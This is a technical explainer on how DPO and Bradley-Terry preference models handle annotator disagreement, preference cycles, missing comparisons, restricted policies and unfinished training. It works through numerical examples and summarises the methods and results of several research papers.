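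The misfit is small in this case. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores predict 61% for each step and 71% for A over C. But a model trained on pooled labels can be badly wrong even when the labels fit the rule perfectly. Suppose one person's ideal is iced coffee 90% of the time, lukewarm 9% and hot 1%, and another person's ideal is the reverse. Under Luce's rule, the first picks lukewarm over iced 9% of the time and the second does so 90% of the time, so the pooled figure is 49.5%. The pooled figures are also 49.5% for lukewarm over hot and 50% for iced over hot. One set of scores fits all three numbers, but it describes an annotator who wants lukewarm coffee a third of the time, while each of these two people wants it only 9% of the time.

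### Two annotators treated as one

Dumoulin and colleagues use the term "annotator misspecification" for an unwanted mismatch between how annotators choose and how the model assumes they choose. They demonstrated it with two simulated coffee drinkers, reusing the two-peaked distribution from their earlier tests. Here the numbers from −10 to 10 represent temperatures. One drinker likes iced coffee, at the narrow peak of −2.5, and provides 40% of the labels. The other likes hot coffee, at the wide peak of 2.5, and provides the other 60%. The dataset does not record which drinker made each choice.

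Pooling labels from a hot-coffee drinker and an iced-coffee drinker differs from having one annotator who likes both. An annotator who likes both would pick lukewarm coffee (0) over iced coffee (−2.5) only about 2% of the time. In the pooled data, lukewarm wins 60% of these comparisons, because the hot-coffee drinker dislikes iced coffee even more than lukewarm. When Dumoulin and colleagues trained a model on the pooled labels with Luce's rule, it missed the temperatures that either drinker liked and produced lukewarm coffee instead.

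They repaired the model by building two annotators into it. They made two copies of the starting model, added a tiny amount of random noise so that the copies could diverge, and predicted each label with a weighted average of the two copies' choice probabilities:

p(A ≻ B) = w₁ π₁(A)/[π₁(A) + π₁(B)] + w₂ π₂(A)/[π₂(A) + π₂(B)],

where the weights w₁ and w₂ sum to one. Training with the usual loss recovered both drinkers' distributions, although no label carried a name. Each drinker may also stand for a whole group of people with similar tastes.

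In a second test, Dumoulin and colleagues used the earlier simulated annotator, who likes sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, and a new one who likes sentences of at most 20. Each annotator's ideal distribution was a language model trained on sentences of the preferred length, and both chose by Luce's rule with length normalisation. The researchers made two datasets from the same pairs of sentences. For the first, a coin flip decided which annotator judged each pair. For the second, a single annotator whose ideal distribution was the average of the two models judged every pair.

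The model trained on the single annotator's labels learned to write both short and long sentences. The model trained on the coin-flip labels wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either of the two models that defined the annotators' ideals. This may be because the annotators' average choice rates barely show that neither annotator likes medium-length sentences best. The annotator who likes short sentences picks medium over long 98% of the time, and the one who likes long sentences does so 16% of the time, which averages to 57%. On average, they pick medium over short 40% of the time.

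The two-annotator fix did not work in this larger setting. It also requires the trainer to know the number of groups in advance. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest replacing the group number with a continuous variable, recording an identifier for each annotator, or using characteristics such as age and location if these predict what people prefer. They also point out that pooled labels can look inconsistent even when each annotator is consistent. Someone who saw only the labels might blame the disagreement on carelessness.

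### DPO ranks responses by average win rate

The lukewarm coffee follows from a general property of DPO's solution. Suppose both responses in each pair come independently from one distribution, as when a trainer samples them from the same model. At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each response's score is zero. This gives, for every response y,

average over y′ of σ(Ω(y) − Ω(y′)) = average over y′ of p(y ≻ y′),

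where Ω is the model's score, p is the true choice probability and y′ is a random opponent. DPO therefore gets every response's average win rate right, even when it can't get every pair right. The left side rises with Ω(y), so the response with the highest average win rate gets the highest score.

This average win rate is a normalised Borda count, a score from voting theory that gives each candidate a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that learning a reward from pooled labels ranks responses by Borda count, and Shirali and colleagues adapted their result to DPO. In DPO, the ranking applies to the ratio π/π_ref, so a response with a high Borda count can still be rare if the reference policy seldom produces it.

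For the two coffee drinkers, a temperature of 1 wins about 78% of its comparisons with random temperatures, while the iced peak wins about 69% and the hot peak about 75%. A compromise that few people hate can therefore outrank each group's favourite.

### Average win rate or average reward?

Whether this is a failure depends on what the trainer wants from a single policy for everyone. Shirali and colleagues argue for maximising the average reward across types of user. Since the absolute level of a type's rewards can't be inferred from labels, adding a constant to all of that type's rewards should not change the outcome. That rules out maximising the reward of the worst-off type, because the constant could change which type is worst off. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards meet this requirement, and the average gives every person equal weight.

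DPO does not maximise this average because the logistic function flattens strong preferences. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people slightly prefer response B to response A, giving B a reward of 1 and A a reward of 0.5. The other 10% find B offensive and give it −10, and give A 0.5. The average reward is 0.5 for A and −0.1 for B. Yet B wins 56% of comparisons, because however much a person dislikes B, they can cast only one vote against it in each comparison.

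The example assumes that a reward of −10 means the same thing to everyone. But under the Bradley-Terry rule, the size of someone's reward differences reflects how consistently they choose. Someone who chooses very consistently on a trivial matter would therefore count for more in the average than someone who has a serious objection but chooses less consistently. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that how to aggregate preferences is a social and policy question, and that in some cases there may be no reward function at all.

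Anonymous labels can't identify the average reward anyway. The 56% for B could also come from people who all have the same rewards, with B's higher by 0.24. The labels would be the same, but the average reward would favour B instead of A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any continuous choice curve, no method can reliably rank responses by average reward from anonymous labels. More labels would not help, since each one comes from an unknown person.

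They looked for disagreements between the two rankings in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated Republicans, Democrats and people with neither leaning as three types, and estimated each type's reward for each answer from how often that type gave it. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" highest, while Borda count favoured "not too likely", which was every type's second or third choice. But the two rankings agreed for most questions, possibly because the three types often answered similarly. Survey respondents also choose their own position from a list, whereas annotators judge which of two texts is better.

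### Correcting for disagreement

A trainer who knows slightly more about the annotators can reduce the error. Let Δ be the reward difference between two responses for a random person, with average m and variance V across people. Shirali and colleagues approximate the pooled choice probability by

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. DPO in effect uses only σ(m). Their corrected version keeps the second term as well, with m as the difference in the policy's implicit rewards.

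Estimating V requires two labels from the same person. The labels can concern different prompts, because a neural network can learn from such pairs how likely one person is to make any two given choices. The trainer can then use the network to predict how often one person would pick A both times if they judged the same pair of responses twice. This rate equals the square of the pooled probability of picking A if everyone is equally likely to pick A. It is higher if people differ, and the excess measures how much they differ.

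In the opening example, one annotator picks A over C 90% of the time and the other 50%. Their average reward difference is 1.10, for which DPO's formula predicts 75%, but the pooled figure is 70%, so DPO would learn a difference of 0.85. The chance that the same person picks A twice is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, which exceeds 0.7² by 0.04. Dividing this excess by the squared slope of the logistic function at 1.10 gives V = 1.14. The corrected prediction is then 69.7%, so DPO with the correction would learn almost exactly the right difference.

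The approximation is inaccurate when people disagree strongly. For the response that 10% of people find offensive, the corrected formula predicts a 72% win rate from the true average and variance, but the actual rate is 56%. The correction still changed which responses the policy favoured in a simulation with 40 possible responses and three types of user. DPO favoured responses in the middle, while both the corrected version and the policy that maximised average reward favoured responses on either side. Doubling the correction made the corrected version favour those responses more strongly.

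### Using only unanimous labels

With a label from every type of user on every pair, a trainer can recover the policy with the highest average reward, less the KL penalty. Suppose there are n equally common types, each following the Bradley-Terry rule. The probability that all of them pick A over B, divided by the probability that all of them pick B over A, is the product of their individual odds. Each type's odds are exp(Δ), so the product is exp(nm), and

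p(A ≻ B, given that all types agree) = σ(nm).

Shirali and colleagues therefore keep only the pairs on which all types agree and train with DPO's loss, with β multiplied by n. In the opening example, both annotators pick A over C 45% of the time and both pick C over A 5% of the time. The odds are 9 to 1, and dividing log 9 by n = 2 gives 1.10, the correct average.

The method wastes every comparison with any disagreement, including half of those between A and C in the opening example. If ten types each pick A 75% of the time, they are unanimous in only about 6% of comparisons. If five of the types pick A 90% of the time and the other five pick it 10% of the time, they are unanimous about once in 85,000 comparisons. The method therefore needs the most data where people disagree the most.

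Shirali and colleagues prove that when there are more than three types, a loss that always leads to the policy with the best average reward cannot learn from split votes. Their theorem covers losses that depend on the two responses only through the policy and the reference policy. The proof considers cases in which all but one or two types are almost certain of their choice, so that only a few patterns of votes can occur. At the correct policy, the slopes of the loss for those patterns must cancel, whatever the undecided types' choice probabilities are. They can do so only if the slope for every split vote is zero.

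Split votes can still be useful despite the theorem. A trainer can use them to fit a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards, relabel the data with the average and then run DPO. This uses all the labels, but the trainer has to train and store a reward model for every type.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B with Anthropic's chatbot data, relabelled by three simulated types of annotator that preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained policy's implicit reward agreed with the true average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. For separate reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. But the researchers redrew the three labels on each pair until they agreed, so the method never discarded any training pairs. The results support the formula but do not show how the method performs when it has to discard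 data.

### Cycles

Disagreement can also produce cycles. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses from best to worst as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the pooled labels form a cycle even though no group's own preferences do.

Cycles that arise in this way can't be very strong. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". A Bradley-Terry annotator behaves as if drawing a ranking at random for each choice, so the probabilities of the three statements can't add up to more than 2, and pooling such annotators doesn't change that limit. If 90% of choices favour A over B, 90% favour B over C and 90% favour C over A, the sum is 2.7, so some individuals must have cyclic preferences themselves. They might judge each pair by a different criterion.

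The policy DPO learns from such a cycle depends on how often each pair is compared. Each response wins 90% of its comparisons against one rival and 10% against the other. If all three responses appear equally often, their average win rates are equal, so DPO scores them equally and returns the reference policy, even though the labels show a strong preference within every pair.

Now suppose that 60% of the sampled responses are A, 20% are B and 20% are C. The average win rates against the other responses become 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.70 for C. C gains because it usually faces A, which it beats, and B suffers for the same reason. Solving the equation for the minimum of the loss gives weights exp(Ω) in the ratio 2:1:4. With a uniform reference policy, DPO gives the following probabilities:

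| Comparison distribution (A, B, C) | β | Trained policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | any | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 1 | (0.29, 0.14, 0.57) |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.5 | (0.19, 0.05, 0.76) |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.1 | (0.001, 0.000, 0.999) |

The annotators' choice probabilities are the same in every row. With uneven sampling, the fitted scores predict that annotators prefer C to B 80% of the time, but they actually prefer B to C 90% of the time.

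### Sampling can change the ranking without a cycle

Chen and colleagues also show that how comparisons are sampled matters even when majorities rank the responses consistently. They mainly study IPO, in which the log of π/π_ref is proportional to the average win rate. DPO ranks these ratios in the same order, so their results about rankings also apply to DPO.

Suppose annotators prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. A majority prefers A to each alternative, but if all three responses are sampled equally often, A's average win rate is 51% and B's is 74%. DPO therefore ranks B above A. It ranks A first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the sampled responses. Chen and colleagues prove that for some consistent sets of majority preferences, the best response can be ranked anywhere except last, depending on how often each pair is compared.

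They also identify a condition that prevents such reversals. Suppose the responses can be ordered so that, whenever X ranks above Y and Y above Z, the preference for X over Z is at least as strong as the preferences for X over Y and for Y over Z. IPO then keeps that order under any sampling. The Bradley-Terry rule and the probit curve both meet this condition. The example breaks it because A's 51% win over C is weaker than B's 99% win over C. For annotators who meet the condition but not the Bradley-Terry rule, sampling changes how far apart the scores are, but not their order.

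The dependence on sampling also matters when developers repeatedly collect labels on the latest model's output. In the 90% cycle, when the model often produces A, C gains because it beats A. Once C is common, B gains because it beats C, and then A gains because it beats B. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO can keep cycling like this. If all responses come from the latest policy and the reference policy stays fixed and uniform, their condition implies that an even mixture of the three responses is unstable in the 90% cycle when β is below about 0.23. If the latest policy also becomes the reference policy each round, the mixture is unstable for every β. Drawing some responses from a fixed source and keeping an older reference policy both help stabilise training.

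### Models that compare responses directly

A general preference model predicts the log-odds for a pair from both responses together, rather than assuming that each response has one score, so it can represent a cycle. Some of these models take both texts as a single input. Comparing 100 responses this way means processing 4,950 pairs, whereas a reward model processes each response once. The predictions can also depend on which text comes first.

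Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by representing each response as a list of numbers, or vector. In the simplest case, it has two numbers, and the log-odds for A over B are

A₁B₂ − A₂B₁.

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the prediction does not depend on which text comes first. Three vectors of equal length, pointing 120 degrees apart, produce a cycle in which every preference is equally strong, and a length of about 1.6 makes each preference 90%. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes A₁ − B₁, which is the Bradley-Terry rule. Vectors with more numbers can represent any pattern of log-odds, and the model still processes each response only once.

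Training a policy is harder, because a response no longer has a value of its own and the trainer has to choose an opponent to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues train the policy to beat its latest version, which requires sampling new responses in every round, whereas DPO needs only a fixed dataset. Other methods look for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival. For the 90% cycle, that policy picks each response a third of the time, however often each appeared in the data. If C beat A only 60% of the time, the policy would pick A and C 44% of the time each and B 11% of the time.

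A general preference model also does not recover average rewards from anonymous labels. In the example with the offensive response, it would correctly learn that the response wins 56% of comparisons, and a policy trained to win comparisons would still favour it.

### Do people really prefer in cycles?

Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with cycles from UltraFeedback, for example by making honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness and helpfulness beat honesty. Their model predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while a Bradley-Terry reward model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% correctly. No set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the best Bradley-Terry results are close to the ceiling of 67%, although the paper compares them to guessing. The test shows that the new model can represent cycles, but the experimenters built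 those cycles into the data.

The new model also did better on ordinary comparisons. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, its best version scored 82.3% against 74.9% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Its longer vectors make it more flexible, which could help even if the data contain no cycles.

The results for trained policies are mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared policies trained with their preference model to policies trained with a Bradley-Terry model in 12 settings on AlpacaEval 2.0. In all 12, the policies trained with their model had higher raw win rates but also wrote longer answers. After correction for length, they did worse than the Bradley-Terry policies in 10 of the 12.

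Chen and colleagues constructed 118 cyclic cases from the human ratings in HelpSteer. For each pair of responses, they picked one rated attribute at random and turned the difference in ratings on that attribute into a choice probability. Comparing A with B on one attribute and B with C on another can create a cycle even if the raters were consistent on every attribute. Real annotators may switch criteria in the same way, but the dataset doesn't show that they do.

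Zhang and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 work on intransitive preferences in people, but they don't measure cycles among people who compare chatbot replies. A dataset with only two replies per prompt, such as Anthropic's, can't reveal cycles, because a cycle needs at least three replies. A direct test would have several people repeatedly judge all three pairs from a set of replies A, B and C, and would record who made each choice. If the probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A added up to more than 2, pooling people with consistent preferences could not explain the result.

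## When does DPO miss the preferences of an annotator who fits its model?

DPO may learn the wrong policy even when a single annotator follows the Bradley-Terry rule exactly, with none of the disagreements or cycles found in pooled labels. This can happen if the comparisons leave out some responses, the policy cannot express the annotator's rewards, or training ends before the loss reaches its minimum.

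### Responses that no comparison connects

The annotator's comparisons for a prompt form a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two responses compared. A path of lines between two responses is enough to determine the difference between their scores. If the graph splits into separate parts, the labels don't determine how the scores in one part compare with those in another.

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B, C and D a probability of 0.25 each, β = 1, and the annotator's weights exp(r) are 3, 1, 12 and 4. The optimal policy is (0.15, 0.05, 0.60, 0.20). If the annotator compares only A with B and C with D, the first response in each pair wins 75% of the time. Every policy that makes A three times as probable as B, and C three times as probable as D, reaches the lowest possible loss, whether the total probability of A and B is 1% or 99%. Plain gradient descent with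 one adjustable log-weight per response would end at (0.375, 0.125, 0.375, 0.125), because each update raises one member of a pair exactly as much as it lowers the other. Adding comparisons of B with D, which D wins 80% of the time, would leave the optimal policy as the only one with the lowest loss.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, argue that DPO is generally exposed to this problem. Its loss can have many minimisers, and only one of them makes the implicit reward equal the true reward plus a constant. They prove that if even one response never appears in a comparison, the loss has no unique minimiser. Training could raise that response's implicit reward and lower all the others by the same amount as each other, keeping the total probability at one without changing any predicted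 choice between the others. In the earlier example with β = 1, where the optimal policy is (0.26, 0.32, 0.42), suppose the annotator compares only A and B. A policy that produces C 99% of the time and splits the other 1% between A and B in the ratio 5 to 6 has the same loss as the optimal policy.

This result is compatible with Dumoulin and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, which assumes that every pair of responses can appear. That assumption holds for unlimited data if both responses come from a reference policy that gives every text some probability, but it fails for any finite dataset. With one labelled pair per prompt, each prompt's graph has a single line joining the two compared responses, and every other response is an isolated dot.

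A language model's responses share parameters, so when several policies fit the labels equally well, the network and the optimiser determine which one training produces. Hong and colleagues tested the outcome on replies written for other prompts, which an annotator would almost never prefer. After DPO training, the implicit rewards of these mismatched replies were not substantially lower than those of ordinary rejected replies, so DPO had not recovered the true reward. Errors on such replies do little harm as long as the model hardly ever produces them, but errors on fluent, relevant text that nobody compared would matter more.

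### The energy-based alternative

The remedy that Hong and colleagues propose starts from the probability that an annotator would prefer one response to all other possible texts:

p(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)),

where the sum runs over every text. They call this the Infinite Preference Model. It is an energy-based model with −r as the energy, and they put DPO's implicit reward in place of r. Maximum likelihood then minimises a KL divergence between two distributions over all texts, which is zero only when they are equal. The implicit reward must therefore equal the true reward up to a constant.

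The formula is Luce's choice rule with every text on the menu, so it and DPO can describe the same annotator. Uniqueness comes from the different data the model requires. Annotators who choose from the full menu compare each text with all the others, so a text they never pick counts as bad, whereas DPO treats a text they never see as unknown.

Nobody can choose from a menu of all texts, so Hong and colleagues approximate the model with a loss called Energy Preference Alignment (EPA). For each prompt it is

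−log [exp(r(x, y_w)) / (exp(r(x, y_w)) + Σ exp(r(x, y′)))],

where r is the implicit reward and the sum now covers the rejected response and some responses to other prompts in the same training batch. Without those mismatched responses, the loss is DPO's. They prove that the approximation error vanishes as the number of samples grows if the negative examples come from a suitable random source, but they choose the actual negatives by a rule of thumb. With finite data, EPA also leaves some texts unconstrained. A text that never enters a batch can gain implicit reward while all the others lose the same amount, just as in DPO.

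EPA did better than DPO in the main comparison, which used each method to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on pairs from UltraFeedback with β = 0.01. EPA won 19.2% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 17.4% for DPO, and scored 7.71 against 7.55 on MT-Bench. When training used all four responses that UltraFeedback has for each prompt, EPA won 22.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the best rival method won 17.3%.

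Other results make it less clear that the theory explains the gain. With pairs, EPA's AlpacaEval score fell from 21.1% with one mismatched response per prompt to 19.2% with two and 16.6% with six, although in theory more of them should bring the loss closer to the ideal. Adding a constant margin to DPO raised its score to 22.3%, and EPA with the same margin reached 23.0%. Hong and colleagues also improved DPO by adding mismatched responses to its training data, though not to EPA's level. EPA needs more computation and memory, which they call a major handicap.

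### Rewards that the policy cannot express

Even if the annotator compares every pair, the policy may be too inflexible to represent the result. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee describe DPO as a projection. Each setting of the policy's parameters gives one implicit reward function, and these functions together form a surface in the space of all reward functions. If the true reward r* lies off the surface, DPO picks the point r on it that minimises

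Σ n(A, B) KL(p*(A ≻ B) ‖ p_r(A ≻ B)),

where n(A, B) is the number of comparisons of A with B, p* gives the annotator's choice probabilities and p_r gives those implied by r. The counts make no difference when the surface contains r*.

Their example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of 1/3. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

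exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1.

Raising A relative to C therefore always lowers B relative to C. The implicit reward difference is βθ for A minus C and −βθ for B minus C. The true differences are 1 and 2, so no θ fits both.

The annotator picks A over C 73% of the time. If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, the loss is lowest when βθ is close to 1. The policy then favours A over B, although the annotator prefers B. The table gives results for β = 1, including those for RLHF with an exact reward and the same one-parameter policy.

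| Training | θ | Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and C | 1.00 | (0.67, 0.09, 0.24) | 0.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | (0.21, 0.48, 0.31) | 1.17 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs A and B | −0.50 | (0.19, 0.51, 0.31) | 1.20 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs B and C | −2.00 | (0.02, 0.87, 0.12) | 1.75 |
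| RLHF with the exact reward | −0.99 | (0.09, 0.66, 0.25) | 1.42 |

Training on comparisons of A with C makes the best response rarer and lowers the average reward below that of the untrained model. If the other two pairs are equally common, this happens once that pair makes up more than about 65% of the comparisons. The table already assumes unlimited labels and exact minimisation. RLHF with the exact reward cannot lower the average reward, because the reference policy has no KL penalty and any policy with a lower average reward would score worse than it on the objective.

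A model with one parameter is an extreme case. Language models have billions of parameters, often far more than a preference dataset has responses, so they may fit all their training pairs closely. The restriction could still affect how the fitted rewards extend to other text. The example proves that DPO can reverse the preferences of an annotator who obeys the Bradley-Terry rule, but it doesn't show how often this happens with large models.

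### AuxDPO

To correct the projection, Gopalan and colleagues add an adjustable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each response in DPO's loss. These corrections let the loss fit the labels even when the policy cannot. Without a constraint they could absorb everything and leave the policy unchanged, so the method, AuxDPO, allows only corrections that would make no difference to RLHF near the reference policy:

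Σ π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters.

In the example, a small increase in θ moves probability from B to A and leaves C's probability unchanged. The constraint therefore requires A and B to have the same correction. These corrections cancel when A is compared with B, so fitting the labels requires 2βθ to equal the true difference of −1. AuxDPO therefore gives θ = −0.5/β regardless of which pairs are most common, as long as the comparison graph is connected. For β = 10 this is −0.050, close to RLHF's −0.053. For β = 1 it is −0.50, while RLHF gives −0.99. The gap is larger at β = 1 because AuxDPO relies on an approximation that is accurate only when β is large.

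Gopalan and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO and with DPO, then tested them on RewardBench V2, counting how often the chosen response had a higher log probability than the rejected one. AuxDPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 32.4% over the starting model's, and DPO raised it by 14.3%. For Qwen3-0.6B, AuxDPO raised accuracy by 18.4% and DPO lowered it by 8.2%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, the Llama model answered 39.3% correctly after AuxDPO, 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before either.

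They also varied how much of each model they trained. AuxDPO had a significant advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small add-on to it, where a limited policy should do the most damage. But AuxDPO also did better when they trained every parameter, which its theory explains less well. If a model has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, the gradients for different responses may all be linearly independent, in which case the constraint forces every correction to be zero. The version for large models enforces the constraint only approximately within each batch and is designed to keep the corrections away from zero. So some of its gain may come from the extra slack in the loss rather than from removing the fault in the example.

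### A lower loss with a lower win rate

When the comparisons cover every response and the policy is flexible enough, minimising the DPO loss gives the optimal policy. Before the loss reaches its minimum, however, a policy with a lower loss can be worse than one with a higher loss. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show this in *Preference learning made easy* by comparing the loss with the win rate, the probability that the annotator prefers the model's response to one from a fixed opponent.

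Consider an annotator who picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, and therefore A over C 93% of the time. The reference policy, which is also the opponent, is (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), and β = 1. Zhang and Ranganath compare two policies that training might reach:

| Policy (A, B, C) | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.07, 0.33) | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
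| (0.56, 0.43, 0.01) | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |

The policy with more C has the lower loss, but it wins less often and has moved further from the reference policy. It also has a lower average reward, 1.59 against 1.63 if C's reward is zero. It therefore does worse on the KL objective that Rafailov and colleagues used to derive DPO.

The loss ranks them this way because it measures errors in predicted choices. The policy that almost never produces C implies that B beats C 97% of the time. The other policy implies 15%, which wrongly favours C. Since the true figure is 60%, the log loss penalises the overconfident prediction more heavily. But a user gains from seeing B instead of C, even if the 97% figure is too high.

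These losses assume that training draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset, so the loss and the win rate can diverge in another way. A model can improve its loss by ranking the responses in the data correctly while lowering its win rate by moving most of its probability to a bad response outside the data. Zhang and Ranganath suggest that these mismatches help explain why developers often stop DPO training early or choose a checkpoint by its win rate.

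They also prove that win rate, possibly after an increasing transformation of the choice probabilities, is the only evaluation that rises with the annotator's preference when each side has just one response and that weights responses by how often the model produces them. These two conditions exclude any measure of variety. In the example, a policy that always produced A would win 87% of comparisons but have an infinite DPO loss, because the annotator sometimes picks B or C. Someone who wants to reproduce an ideal distribution of text would not want that policy.

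Training directly for win rate does not guarantee a better model either. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, using a judge model both to relabel the data and to measure win rates. Models trained by RLHF with a learned reward won between 55% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model, depending on β. When they replaced the learned reward with the judge's own choice probabilities, which describe the annotator more accurately, the range fell to between 42% and 55%. They attribute the worse results to difficulties in optimisation.

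### Telling these faults from a false account of the annotator

DPO can show some of the same symptoms when its model of the annotator is wrong, including sensitivity to how the responses are sampled. Chen and colleagues' theorem rules out this sensitivity when the annotator follows the Bradley-Terry rule, but it assumes an unrestricted policy. The one-parameter policy switched from favouring A to favouring B when the pair counts changed, even though its annotator followed the rule exactly. Sensitivity to sampling alone therefore does not show that the annotator breaks the rule.

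A better test starts without a language model. An experimenter could take a few responses to one prompt, collect many labels on every pair and fit an unconstrained score to each response. If no set of scores reproduces the choice probabilities, the Bradley-Terry account is false for those responses, and a larger policy or longer training cannot fix that. If a set of scores reproduces them, the experimenter can compare the score differences with the policy's implicit rewards and look for other causes of DPO's errors.

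| Cause | Do free scores fit every pair? | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| False account of the annotator | No | The misfit remains with more labels and a larger policy |
| Missing comparisons | Yes | Policies with equal training loss disagree about unconnected responses, and labels that connect them remove the disagreement |
| Restricted policy | Yes | The policy misfits pairs in its own training data, and the misfit shrinks when more parameters can change |
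| Unfinished training | Yes | The loss on the training pairs keeps falling with more training |

In the one-parameter example, freely chosen scores of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C match the annotator's choices exactly. The policy trained mostly on A and C predicts that A beats B 88% of the time, but the annotator picks A only 27% of the time. The annotator's labels are consistent, so the error must come from the policy.

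The responses in such a test should be fairly close in quality. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that the Bradley-Terry rule's prediction for a third pair is very sensitive to small changes in the other two probabilities when those are near 0 or 1. If C beats B 2% of the time and A beats C 99.99% of the time, the rule predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time. If A beats C 98.01% of the time instead, the prediction is 50.1%. An experimenter with only a few dozen labels on A and C could easily confuse those two rates and might blame the annotator for an error in the estimate.
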